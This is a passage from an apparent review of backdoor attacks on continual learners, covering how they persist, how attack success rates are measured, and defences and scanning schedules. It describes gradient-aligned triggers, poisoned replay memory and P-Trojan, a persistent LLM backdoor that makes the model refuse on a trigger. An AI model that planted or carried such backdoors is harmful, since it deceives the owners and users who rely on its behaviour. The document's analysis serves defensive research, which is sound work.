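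$M$ can also be large when the gradients point the same way, because it depends on their lengths too. If the clean gradient has a length of 0.1 and the backdoor gradient a length of 2.0, for example, the mismatch is 1.9. If the weights then move a total distance of 1, the limit allows the backdoor loss to rise from 0.05 to at least 1.95, which corresponds to the probability of the attacker's class falling from 95% to 14%. Such unequal lengths are likely because Li and colleagues measure the mismatch in the clean network before it learns the backdoor, when they expect the backdoor gradient to be much longer than the clean one.

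The bound also treats the loss as a fixed function of the weights. If the output layer grows, each new class adds a logit to the softmax, which changes the loss even before any training. The bound has no term for this change, so only the experiments support the claim that the backdoor persists in Class-IL.

### From graphs to images

The formula for gradient agreement applies to any network that learns by small gradient steps, including image classifiers. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) showed that an attacker can match gradients with nearly imperceptible changes to images, and the attack worked on networks trained from scratch on ImageNet. But it was designed to make the network misclassify a particular unaltered image, with no trigger and no later tasks. The paper therefore shows that gradient matching is feasible with images, but doesn't test whether the attack's effect survives learning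 new tasks.

BadGCL's trigger is more closely tied to graphs. It adds nodes whose features the attacker can choose, while a patch on a photograph has to replace part of the picture, so it may offer fewer ways to imitate the clean gradient. Requiring a similar shift at every layer also doesn't transfer directly, because the layers of a network such as ResNet18 produce representations of different sizes. That requirement helped on graphs but wasn't essential. Without it, BadGCL's ASR on CoraFull with PDGNNs fell from 98.7% to 92.5% in Class-IL and from 99.5% to 95.8% in Task-IL. The trigger in that test still used extra nodes and message passing, so these results don't estimate the ASR on images.

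The argument also depends on the learner preserving its old classes, which replay seems to do more easily on graphs than on images. In the comparison by Niu and colleagues, the best replay method on CoraFull reached a Class-IL accuracy of 81.0%, close to the 81.2% from joint training on all the data. On the image benchmark Split CIFAR-100, iCaRL fell much further short of joint training. A backdoor that depends on the clean classes should be less likely to survive when those classes are less well preserved. Penalties on weight changes may protect it even less. EWC, which uses such penalties, reached a Class-IL accuracy of only 8.5% on OGB-Arxiv, so it left little clean knowledge for a backdoor to share.

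### Aligned gradients in language models

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models with an attack called P-Trojan. The attacker chooses a short string of tokens as the trigger so that the clean and backdoor gradients align at the network's last layer, then trains the model on clean and triggered text and releases it. The poisoned examples equal 40% of the training set in size. The attacker controls all the training before release but knows nothing about the user's later fine-tuning.

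The target task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the trigger made the model refuse to answer. The simulated user fine-tuned the model on clean reviews, then on programming and mathematics. Cui and colleagues (AAAI, March 2026) claim over 99% persistence, defined as the final ASR divided by the ASR at release. The final ASR was 99% or 100% across three small models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters.

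A second attack provides a good control for the effect of gradient alignment. It also optimised its trigger, but only to produce the refusal, without matching the gradients. Its ASR fell from 100% on all three models at release to between 15% and 29% at the end, so better trigger tokens alone don't explain P-Trojan's durability.

The 100% ASR depends on the data the user fine-tunes on. In the second round of fine-tuning, the user mixed clean film reviews into the programming and mathematics data, at least for the two larger models. With those reviews, the largest model had an ASR of 100% and an accuracy on reviews of 88%. Without them, the ASR fell to 67% and the accuracy to 81%. Freezing part of the network also kept the ASR at 100%, but accuracy on the programming task dropped from about 46% to 10%. Gradient agreement predicts the effect of the reviews, since training on the clean task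 strengthens an aligned backdoor and training on other tasks may not. The accompanying proof assumes that updates follow the clean task's gradient, which need not be true when the user trains on mathematics.

In these experiments, the attacker's answer doesn't have to compete with a growing set of classes. The model keeps the same vocabulary, and a prompt about a film review shows which task it belongs to. Learning to solve equations doesn't add a new possible label for the review. The test closest to Class-IL was fine-tuning on reviews with five grades of sentiment instead of two, and the ASR was still 100% afterward. But that was a single change of task, and the attacker's answer was a refusal rather than one of the grades.

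Li and colleagues tested a version of P-Trojan, adapted to graph networks, with competing classes. Its final ASR was between 84% and 91% in Task-IL but only between 58% and 69% in Class-IL, and it lowered Class-IL accuracy on CoraFull with PDGNNs from 78% to 59%. The Latent Task Backdoor, another baseline in the same Class-IL tests, ended at 6% or less, so P-Trojan's aligned gradients may have helped considerably. Even so, the backdoor persisted far less than Cui and colleagues report for language models.

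## Are the reported success rates comparable?

Two studies tested Narcissus, a clean-label attack, on learners that kept training afterwards. Guo and colleagues reported an average attack success rate of 73% with LwF on Split CIFAR-10. Nguyen and colleagues reported between 14% and 58% with L2P and DualPrompt on pictures of 200 bird species, depending on the learner and the surrogate images. Much of the apparent disagreement about how long the attack lasts could come from how the two teams counted successes.

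### What a network scores without a backdoor

A network that completely ignores the trigger still has a targeted ASR above zero, because it assigns some images to the attacker's class anyway. Let $q$ be the share of test images that really belong to that class, $r$ the share of those that the network recognises, and $e$ the share of all other images that it mistakes for that class. The ASR without any backdoor is then

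$$b = q\,r + (1-q)\,e$$

The table gives this floor for a network that guesses and for one that is 90% accurate and spreads its mistakes evenly:

| Candidate classes | Network guesses | 90% accurate, test includes the attacker's class | 90% accurate, test excludes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |

With two classes and a known task, an ASR of 50% can therefore come from a network that has learned nothing or from a very good one. If the trigger sends a share $m$ of the remaining images to the attacker's class, the measured ASR is $A = b + (1-b)\,m$, so the trigger's real effect is

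$$m = \frac{A-b}{1-b}$$

Guo and colleagues do not say whether their test images included the attacker's class, but in one experiment they put the trigger on equal numbers of training images from both classes of task 1. If they tested on the same mix, half the test images would count as successes even if the trigger did nothing, and Narcissus's 73% success rate would mean that the trigger changed the answer on only 46% of the other half. With 200 classes, at most about 0.5% of test images would count as successes without the trigger's help, so the figures from Nguyen and colleagues need almost no correction. The corrected 46% falls within the range that Nguyen and colleagues report.

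Chance successes can also make differences between attacks look smaller. On Split CIFAR-10 with LwF, the Latent Task Backdoor succeeded 90% of the time and BadNets 75%, a gap of 15 points. If the chance success rate is 50%, rescaling the results so that chance counts as 0% and perfect success as 100% would give 80% and 50%, a gap of 30 points.

In Class-IL the floor falls as classes arrive, which can look like backdoor forgetting. Suppose the test includes the attacker's class, and the trigger always switches the network's answer to that class on 60% of the images from other classes. The ASR is 80% with two classes and 64% with ten, so a researcher would report 16 points of forgetting although the trigger works as well as before. Leaving the attacker's class out of the test would reduce this false decline to under four points, provided the network stays 90% accurate.

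### Errors that forgetting adds

Untargeted ASR counts every wrong answer, so its floor is the network's ordinary error rate. If forgetting has cut accuracy on old classes to 60%, the ASR is 40% before anyone adds a trigger. In this invented example, the backdoor fades steadily while the learner forgets:

| | After the poisoned task | After four more tasks | After nine more tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
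| Accuracy without the trigger | 95% | 60% | 20% |
| Share of correct answers that the trigger spoils | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| Untargeted ASR | 91% | 76% | 86% |

The ASR falls and then rises again, even though the trigger has lost two-thirds of its effect by the end. A reader who saw only the last row might think the backdoor had recovered.

Zhong and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting accuracy on both triggered and clean images, for poisoned and unpoisoned learners. But their measure has its own lower limit. In the Domain-IL version of Permuted MNIST, their false label was the digit 0, and zeros make up 9.8% of the test images. A learner with a perfect backdoor would label every triggered image 0 and so still get the zeros right. The 14% accuracy on triggered images that they report for EWC is therefore close to the lowest this attack could reach.

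In the usual Class-IL version, the digits of each new shuffle count as new classes. A perfect backdoor planted in the first task would then reduce accuracy on images from later tasks to zero. Zhong and colleagues describe a fall to "nearly zero" for DGR, which is therefore more likely to be a Class-IL result, unless they were rounding down from about 10%.

### One network, several averages

Researchers who track a backdoor over several tasks have many numbers to summarise, because they can test the network after each task and on images from each task so far. These are invented ASRs for a backdoor planted in the first of four tasks:

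| Tested after | Images from task 1 | Images from task 2 | Images from task 3 | Images from task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 98% | | | |
| Task 2 | 90% | 80% | | |
| Task 3 | 70% | 50% | 30% | |
| Task 4 | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0% |

Three different attack success rates are all correct for the same network. Averaging the first column gives 77%, averaging the last row gives 20%, and the final rate on first-task images is 50%.

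Li and colleagues report the last entry of the first column, while Nguyen and colleagues average the last row. Guo and colleagues' main results appear to be averages, but they do not specify which tests these cover.

The ordinary attacks' averages in the LwF experiment, between 73% and 75%, make more sense once the floor is included. Suppose a backdoor has an ASR of 98% for two or three of five tasks and then fails completely, roughly as Guo and colleagues describe. If its ASR then drops to zero, the five-task average is 39% or 59%. If it drops only to 50%, the average is 69% or 79%. The reported averages fall between 69% and 79%, so they may come from backdoors that had no effect by the end.

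Averaging the last row can also hide a trigger's failure on a single task. Nguyen and colleagues found a final ASR of 71% with CODA-Prompt and 20 tasks. The trigger could have worked on 71% of images from every task, or on 75% of images from the first nineteen tasks and none from the newest.

### The attacks side by side

The table compares what each attack assumed and how researchers tested it. "Honest tasks afterwards" counts the tasks the learner trained on after the attacker stopped interfering. The CBACL entry describes the attack as *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* tested it.

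| Attack | Attacker controls | Tasks controlled | Scenario | Aim | Honest tasks afterwards | Measure | Assumption fails when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umer and Polikar | 1% of one task's data | Last task | Class-IL, among others | Untargeted | 0 | Accuracy on triggered first-task images | The learner rejects old labels in new data |
| Zhong and colleagues | 0.1% to 5% of a task's data | One, or several | All three | Untargeted | 9 when poisoning the first of ten tasks, 0 when poisoning the last | Accuracy on triggered images | The learner forgets the backdoor with its old classes |
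| Blind task backdoor | Loss code | Every task | Not reported, probably Task-IL | Targeted | 0 | Average ASR | The owner replaces the code |
| Latent Task Backdoor | One task's training | One | Not reported, probably Task-IL | Targeted | 4 or 9 | Average ASR | Important neurons change, or a new class outscores the target |
| CBACL | Part of the data and the loss | Every task | Class-IL | Targeted | 0 | Final ASR, averaged over tasks | Access ends |
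| Jiang and colleagues | All training before release | Before release | Class-IL | Untargeted | 1 | ASR, apparently on old classes only | The owner discards the released output layer |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Up to 25 images of one class | One | Class-IL | Targeted | 4, 9 or 19 | Final ASR, averaged over tasks | The surrogate's prompts or network differ too much from the victim's |
| BadGCL | Training and part of the data | First task | Task-IL and Class-IL | Targeted | 19 to 34 | Final ASR on first-task nodes | New tasks push the weights against the backdoor |
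| PBTO | A few early training examples | Not in the abstract | Class-IL | Targeted | Not in the abstract | Final ASR | The surrogate's stable directions differ from the victim's |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that incremental learners are highly vulnerable to backdoors, while Guo and colleagues conclude that existing backdoors do not last in them. Both teams built on the same public code, tested several of the same learners and put a BadNets-style patch on images from the first task. They differed mainly in how they measured success and which data they used. Zhong and colleagues counted any misclassification as a success and tested mostly on shuffled digits. Guo and colleagues counted only predictions of one chosen class and compared existing attacks on photographs. Zhong and colleagues also found a weaker effect on photographs, so the two sets of results differ less than the conclusions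 suggest.

Their explanations still conflict. General forgetting, which Zhong and colleagues blame for the weaker effect, cannot fully explain it, because in Guo and colleagues' LwF experiment the ordinary backdoors faded while clean accuracy stayed between 81% and 86% under all attacks.

Differences in the scenario column explain much of the disagreement over the Latent Task Backdoor, which had an ASR of about 90% in its original tests but 6% or less when Li and colleagues adapted it to graphs in Class-IL. A 50% chance level can't explain the gap, because correcting for it only lowers the 90% to 80%. The move from images to graphs may also have weakened the attack.

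New classes seem to help the backdoor by Jiang and colleagues, but Nguyen and colleagues found that the attack success rate was lowest with 20 tasks for all six learners. A new class that outscores the old ones helps the first attack, which is untargeted and succeeds with any wrong prediction, but hinders the second, which needs the model to predict a specific target class.

It remains unclear whether learners with better memories preserve backdoors better, as Zhong and colleagues and Li and colleagues argue. The prompt-based learners point the other way. These are the results of Nguyen and colleagues with 20 tasks:

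| Learner | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| L2P | 60.5% | 98.2% |
| DualPrompt | 66.0% | 96.2% |
| CODA-Prompt | 70.9% | 71.3% |
| HiDe-Prompt | 70.9% | 93.8% |

L2P was the least accurate learner and kept the backdoor best. However, the attacker's surrogate was also an L2P learner, so the ranking may reflect how closely each victim resembled the surrogate. Clean accuracy is also an imperfect measure of memory, because a learner can score badly on classes it never learned well. Repeating the attack with each of the four designs as the surrogate would show whether L2P kept the backdoor best because it matched the surrogate.

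### A minimum fair test

A fair test of persistence would use Class-IL, poison one early task and then train on enough clean tasks to distinguish a slow decline from random variation. Guo and colleagues report a spread of about three points for many of their ASRs. If two measured rates vary independently with a standard deviation of three points, their difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\times 3 \approx 4.2$ points. A backdoor that loses one point per task would lose four points over a five-task sequence, which could easily be noise, but 19 points over a twenty-task sequence.

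The variation may be larger in some studies. With EEIL on CIFAR-10, the basic attack by Jiang and colleagues had an ASR of 99% with a patch four pixels wide, 90% with five pixels and 99% with six. There is no obvious reason for the middle size to work worst, so repeated runs of this attack might well differ by several points.

After every task, researchers should report the ASR separately for images from each task so far, leaving out images that already belong to the attacker's class. They should also report clean accuracy on the same classes. Readers could then compute any of the averages above and subtract the errors that forgetting causes.

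A fair test also needs two controls: a random patch on the poisoned learner, and the real trigger on a clean learner trained on the same tasks.

The clean learner can even reveal that a trigger differs from its description. Guo and colleagues describe their static trigger as a small patch in the bottom right corner with every pixel set to 0. That corner is nearly always black in MNIST, so if 0 means black, the patch changes almost nothing. Yet they report that on Split MNIST, the network classifies more than 90% of clean images correctly and about 90% of triggered images as the attacker's class. A network could not do both if the two sets of images were nearly identical, so either the patch or the pixel scale must have differed from the description.

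The order of the classes determines which class the attacker targets and which similar classes arrive later. The choice of target class made a large difference for the perturbation attack SAE. A fair test therefore needs several class orders, as well as learners with and without replay.

Several studies already meet some of these requirements:

| Requirement | Studies that meet it |
|---|---|
| Class-IL with at least ten tasks | Zhong and colleagues; Nguyen and colleagues; Li and colleagues |
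| One early poisoning, then honest training | The same three; Jiang and colleagues; Guo and colleagues for the latent backdoor; PBTO |
| ASR after every task | In part: Guo and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues, for some learners |
| Clean accuracy on old classes | Zhong and colleagues; in part Li and colleagues, as an average loss |
| Random trigger | Jiang and colleagues |
| Same trigger on a clean learner | Zhong and colleagues; Nguyen and colleagues, for two learners; in part Jiang and colleagues, before the extension only |
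| Several class orders | Li and colleagues, on one dataset; in part Jiang and colleagues, who varied the starting classes |
| Learners with and without replay | In part: Li and colleagues, whose Class-IL learner without replay first infers the task |

Existing work is furthest from meeting the last requirement. In Task-IL, Guo and colleagues probably compared learners with and without replay, and the average ASR was about 90% for both. That is weak evidence about Class-IL, where EWC and similar learners forget nearly everything. The prompt-based learners remember old classes without replay, so adding a replay memory to one of them would allow a direct comparison.

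The whole test would take 220 to 260 hours, or about ten days, on hardware like that used by Nguyen and colleagues, and researchers may object that this is too much computing time. Two learners, five class orders and a clean copy of every run make 20 training sequences. Nguyen and colleagues needed 8 to 10 hours for each learner on ImageNet-R and about 12 hours to prepare a trigger. The estimate includes a new trigger for each class order.

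## How can a defender check a model that keeps changing?

Researchers can measure an attack success rate (ASR) because they made the trigger. The owner of a suspicious model usually doesn't know the trigger, so they can't run the tests in the previous section and have to look for indirect signs of a backdoor. Most methods for finding these signs assume the model has finished training.

In continual learning, the poisoned data may be gone by the time a defender checks the model. If an attacker poisoned the piano-and-guitar task and the owner deleted those pictures before training the model on violins, nobody can search them for a trigger. The owner may also lack the clean piano pictures needed to repair the model. Because every update can strengthen or weaken a backdoor, a clean scan after the third task is only weak evidence that the model is clean after the fourth.

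A backdoor aimed at a future class is especially hard to find early. In the attack by Jiang and colleagues, the trigger has almost no effect until the owner adds a class, so the first scan may find nothing. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, by Yang, Xu and colleagues, measured a similar effect with a backdoor that activates when the model is compressed. The trigger worked on 0.4% of images in the original network and on 99.99% after the owner pruned half of it. Two standard defences applied before the pruning, fine-pruning and I-BAU, still left attack success rates of 83% and 76% after it.

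### Poisoned replay memory

A learner that stores old images for replay may also store poisoned ones. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* points out that replaying them can keep reinforcing the link between the trigger and the attacker's class.

In a hypothetical example, an attacker poisons 5% of the images in the first of ten equal-sized tasks. The learner stores up to 500 images, chosen at random in equal numbers from every task so far.

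| After task | Pictures from task 1 | Poisoned pictures, on average | Share of the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| 2 | 250 | 12.5 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 100 | 5 | 1% |
| 10 | 50 | 2.5 | 0.5% |

If half of the pictures in each training step come from the memory, poison makes up 2.5% of the training data in task 2 and still about 0.3% in task 10. Zhong and colleagues found that 0.1% could do clear damage. But they used about 60 different poisoned images, while this memory repeats the same two or three, and the network might memorise those individually instead of learning the trigger.

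The memory also becomes harder to check automatically as classes accumulate. With 100 classes, a memory of 500 pictures holds only five per class, too few to separate clean and poisoned groups reliably. The filter in *Robust Dynamic Expansion* does not try to split classes with fewer than ten examples. At five seconds per picture, a person could look through all 500 in about 40 minutes. They would probably notice false labels and visible patches but miss a faint trigger.

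Learners that generate old examples need a different remedy. In the earlier experiment with DGR, the generator had learned to draw the trigger on new digits, so the learner would have kept training on triggered images even if the owner had deleted the poisoned ones. The owner would have to repair or replace the generator as well as the classifier.

### What the standard defences assume

Activation clustering filters the training data. The owner divides the images of each class into two groups by the activations they produce in the network, and inspects any class whose groups are clearly separate. This only works if the owner still has the poisoned images and the network processes them differently from clean images of the same class.

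Neural Cleanse needs no poisoned images because it tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign other images to that class, and it flags any class whose pattern is unusually small. It therefore works best against a compact trigger with a single target class, and it can't examine a class the model hasn't learned yet.

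Pruning removes neurons that seem to carry the backdoor, assuming the model can still classify the ordinary classes without them. Unlearning methods such as I-BAU instead search for perturbations that make the network err, then train it to classify the perturbed images correctly. These methods need clean images, but they don't have to recover the exact trigger.

STRIP and SentiNet inspect inputs while the model is in use. STRIP blends an incoming picture with several others and raises an alarm if the prediction hardly changes. SentiNet finds the region that most influences the prediction and tests whether pasting it onto other pictures changes their predictions. Both methods assume the trigger overrides the rest of the picture. They can still be used after the training data are gone, but the owner has to recalibrate them after each update because the model's normal predictions change. They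 also slow down every prediction and detect a backdoor only once somebody uses the trigger.

Papers on persistent backdoor attacks report weak results for several of these standard detectors.

### Removing a backdoor with BI-BAU

Zhu and colleagues compared several defences on backdoored ResNet18 models trained on CIFAR-10. Each defender had 5% of the clean training data. The table shows results in per cent, with averages over eight attacks. ANP is a pruning method, and BI-BAU (blind inversion-backdoor adversarial unlearning) is their own method.

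| Defence | ASR, BadNets | ASR, Narcissus | Average ASR | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 89.9 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.4 | 80.9 | 28.1 | 89.2 |
| ANP | 0.2 | 97.5 | 15.3 | 85.8 |
| I-BAU | 1.5 | 99.7 | 33.8 | 86.8 |
| SAU | 2.4 | 10.3 | 10.0 | 83.8 |
| BI-BAU | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 85.6 |

Every method defeated BadNets, but three of them failed against Narcissus, so stopping a simple patch is poor evidence that a defence works in general. The rates also depend on the setup. Against SIG, another clean-label attack, I-BAU left an ASR of 94% in these tests but 39% in those by Yang, Xu and colleagues.

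BI-BAU follows from Zhu and colleagues' theory of complete unlearning. For each clean picture, it looks for a change that activates the backdoor while preserving the features of the picture's true class. It then trains the model on the changed picture with the correct label. A penalty similar to EWC limits changes to weights that matter for clean pictures, while another term encourages changes to weights that matter for the backdoor. The version in the table does not require the defender to know the attacker's target class.

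The repair lowered clean accuracy by about four points on ResNet18 and eight on a vision transformer. On the transformer, it reduced the average ASR from 85% to 5%, but brief retraining with a few poisoned images raised it to 19%. Zhu and colleagues also designed two attacks specifically against BI-BAU. The defence kept the ASR to about 6% under these attacks, but clean accuracy fell by almost 18 points. Running time is a smaller concern, since BI-BAU took 418 seconds on ResNet18, compared with 308 for standard training.

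The main experiments did not test BI-BAU in a sequence of tasks. Zhu and colleagues describe planting and removing a backdoor as continual learning, but the classes stay the same throughout. To use BI-BAU in Class-IL, an owner would need clean images of both the old and new classes. Five per cent of CIFAR-10 is 2,500 images, five times as many as the 500-image memory holds. During the repair, the model would also relearn the false rule from any poisoned images in that memory.

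Losing a few points of accuracy to a repair matters more in Class-IL, because the owner may not have enough old data to recover them. Repairing the model after each of ten updates might therefore do more harm than repairing it once, when the owner has reason to suspect a backdoor. A useful experiment would be to repair a poisoned learner after an early task, continue training on clean tasks and measure whether the backdoor returns.

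Logit-margin repulsion, proposed by Yang, Xu and colleagues, needs much less clean data. It identifies a likely target class, trains the model to keep that class's logit well below the highest other logit on clean images from other classes, and prunes features that support the backdoor. With clean data equal to 1% of the test set, the average ASR fell to 0.5% for nine ordinary attacks and 0.7% for three that activate only after the model is compressed. But the training creates a margin only for existing classes, so it offers no clear protection against a backdoor that targets a class the owner adds later.

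### A detection test in a continual learner

Zhong and colleagues tested activation clustering on a DGR learner that had trained on ten tasks of Permuted MNIST. They poisoned only the last task, adding the trigger to 3,000 of its 60,000 images and labelling them all "0". The clustering flagged 2,896 of the poisoned images (96.5%) and 125 clean ones. The average of the flagged images clearly showed the trigger.

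Zhong and colleagues suggest correcting the labels of the flagged images, fine-tuning the model on them and repeating the process after every task. They don't report how well the trigger worked after such a repair. The 104 poisoned images that the clustering missed make up 0.17% of the training set, which is more than the smallest share that did clear damage in their attack experiments. The missed images may be less harmful than average, though, because the method groups images by the model's predictions and may have missed some that the model still classified correctly despite the trigger.

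Their procedure also relies on the share of poisoned data, which the researchers knew but an owner wouldn't. It identifies a suspicious cluster partly by checking whether the cluster's size matches that share. They tested it in Domain-IL, where every task contains all ten digits, so the false zeros could be compared with real ones. In standard Class-IL, poison with an old label would have no clean examples of that class around it, although a simple check of the labels would expose it.

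The test shows that clustering can find poisoned images while the owner still has them. It doesn't show whether clustering can find a backdoor planted nine tasks earlier, since the owner may have since deleted the images that caused it.

### Filtering each task before it does lasting damage

Robust Dynamic Expansion is a defence designed for continual learners. It keeps a pre-trained vision transformer frozen and adds a small "expert", consisting of one layer and a classifier, for each task. It freezes each expert when its task ends. This protects old experts from later poison but also prevents later training from removing a backdoor, so the filtering has to catch poisoned data before the expert is frozen.

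The first step, purification, begins by setting aside images that fail the label check described earlier. The method then splits each class into two groups using the frozen network's features. It assumes that images with the same trigger lie close together, so it keeps the more spread-out group and sets aside the compact one. But it keeps both groups if they are similar in size and the class is not unusually large, since a class can have natural varieties, such as grand and upright pianos.

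Selective recovery then tries to put useful images back. After training the new expert on the purified data, the method uses the most confident expert to predict a label for each image that purification set aside. Suppose the attacker has added a trigger to an image of a guitar and labelled it "piano". If the expert predicts "guitar" and the image passes a further test, the method returns it to the training data with the correct label. Training on this image also teaches the expert to ignore the trigger.

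That further test compares the gradient for the image with the gradient for a typical member of the proposed class. If $h$ contains the features that enter the classifier and $p_y$ is the probability of the proposed class, the gradient for that class's output weights is

$$\nabla_{w_y}L = (p_y-1)\,h$$

The factor $p_y-1$ is negative for both the image and the typical member, so it cancels when the method compares the directions of the two gradients:

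$$\cos(\nabla,\nabla_{\text{typical}}) = \cos(h,h_{\text{typical}})$$

Apart from numerical effects, the gradient test therefore measures only whether the image's features resemble those of the proposed class. The paper reports that gradients separate correct from incorrect labels better than feature distances do, but the two measurements used different features, which could explain the difference.

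To classify a new picture, the learner selects the expert whose stored class averages include the one nearest to the picture's features, then uses that expert's classifier. The table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR, in per cent, from single training runs:

| Dataset | Accuracy without poison | BadNets | Latent Task Backdoor | CBACL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-10 | 99.3 | 99.1 / 0.4 | 99.0 / 0.3 | 99.2 / 0.5 |
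| Split CIFAR-100 | 93.2 | 90.9 / 0.1 | 92.2 / 0.1 | 91.5 / 0.5 |
| Split Tiny-ImageNet | 93.5 | 91.2 / 0.2 | 92.1 / 1.2 | 91.8 / 0.5 |

The undefended ASRs given earlier, between 1% and 68%, come from the same Class-IL benchmarks. They provide an independent check of how strong the attacks are under renewed poisoning, but don't show whether the attacks persist without it.

The defended network's ASR of 0.4% on CIFAR-10 suggests that the test left out images of the attacker's own class. GEM's undefended ASR of 11% under CBACL is therefore more likely to reflect a weak backdoor than chance.

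### How strong is the evidence for this defence?

The best comparison keeps the same experts but removes the filtering and recovery. Over three runs with BadNets on CIFAR-100, the ASR averaged 27.5% without them and 0.1% with them, and clean accuracy was about 90% and 91%, respectively. Comparisons with the other learners are less fair because Robust Dynamic Expansion trained for six passes through the data, while the others apparently trained for one. Some of the other learners' results also look like copying errors. On Tiny-ImageNet with CBACL, for example, two learners have the same accuracy (54.17%) and the same ASR (43.91%).

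Older defences did poorly in these sequences. Averaged over the three attacks and three datasets, the ASR was 23% for fine-tuning and 20% for fine-tuning with SAM, compared with 27% for the undefended learners. AIBD and RGAN, which are more specialised, averaged 47% and 54%. Each result comes from a single run, so we can't conclude that these two defences made matters worse, but we also shouldn't assume that a defence for static models will work in a continual learner.

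Much of Robust Dynamic Expansion's success probably comes from the simple label check. The attacks appear to use one fixed target class, so the poisoned samples have a label from outside the current task in four of five tasks on CIFAR-10, nine of ten on CIFAR-100 and 19 of 20 on Tiny-ImageNet. Clustering is needed only in the task that contains the target class. It seems to have worked there, because if the ASR averages 0.07% over ten tasks, it can't exceed 0.7% in any one of them.

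The benchmark does not include clean-label attacks or an untargeted attack like that of Zhong and colleagues, which takes its false labels from the current task, and the label check would not stop either. The paper acknowledges that purification may fail when triggered images closely resemble clean ones in the network's features, and its theoretical guarantee assumes that the two are well separated. A system with no clear boundaries between tasks would lack the list of expected classes that the label check needs.

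The contribution of selective recovery is unclear. In the three-run experiment, clean accuracy was 91.4% without the recovered images and 91.2% with them. In a separate test that added the parts of the defence one at a time, recovery raised accuracy from 62% to 91%. The learners in that test apparently chose experts by confidence until the final step, so recovery may help mainly when a learner chooses experts poorly.

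The defence adds about half a million weights per task, so the network grows from 86 million to 91 million after ten tasks. It stores class averages and gradients instead of images, so there is no replay memory to poison, but an attacker could still poison a class average. It assumes the pre-trained network is clean, so it offers no protection if an attacker has already put a backdoor there.

### When to check

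Each check has to happen while the evidence it needs is available. New data need checking before training, so that poison never reaches the model, and again before deletion. A scan for a new target class has to wait until the model has learned that class. These constraints suggest the following schedule:

| When | What to check | How | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first update | Downloaded model | Scan all existing classes and save a copy | A backdoor that waits for a new class |
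| Before each update | New data | Compare labels with the expected classes and cluster the images with a separate, trusted network | Poison that resembles clean images of its class |
| Before each update | Replay memory | Confirm that every picture passed an earlier check and has not changed since | Poison that passed the earlier check |
| Before each update | Training code | Compare it with a trusted copy | A flaw already in that copy |
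| After each update | Model | Scan old and new classes as possible targets | Triggers that the scan cannot reconstruct |
| After each update, before deleting data | New data and pictures chosen or generated for replay | Cluster them with the updated model | Poison that the model processes like clean data |

Clustering the new data twice, once with a separate frozen network and once with the updated model, is useful because the two have different weaknesses. An attacker who poisons the data can't influence the frozen network, but that network may hardly respond to the trigger. The updated model may respond strongly because it has learned the trigger, but by then it already contains the backdoor and the owner has to undo the update.

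A model's owner can save a copy after each task. At four bytes per weight, a network with 91 million weights takes up about 360 megabytes, so storing a copy for each task is practical. If a scan finds a backdoor after the sixth task, the owner can test the earlier copies to find when it appeared, return to the last clean one and retrain without the suspicious data. Any tasks learned since then also need retraining, which is impossible if their data are gone.

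Scanning the model is likely to be the largest regular cost. If each scan examines every class and each of $T$ tasks adds $k$ classes, scanning after every task requires

$$k\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

class searches. For ten tasks of ten classes, that is 550 searches, compared with 100 for a single scan at the end. An owner could save time by searching only the new classes after most updates. They would still need to scan all the classes regularly, because an update can strengthen a backdoor aimed at an old one.

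False alarms also accumulate. If a scan wrongly flags 5% of clean models and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 clean updates is 64%. A stricter threshold lowers this chance but misses more backdoors. A second detection method that relies on different assumptions can help decide whether an alarm justifies the effort of repairing the model.

The owner should run the final scan on the exact version they will release. If they compress the network after the last task, they need to scan it again, since the backdoor studied by Yang, Xu and colleagues was almost inactive before pruning. A clean result covers only the existing classes, so the owner has to repeat the scan when they add another class.
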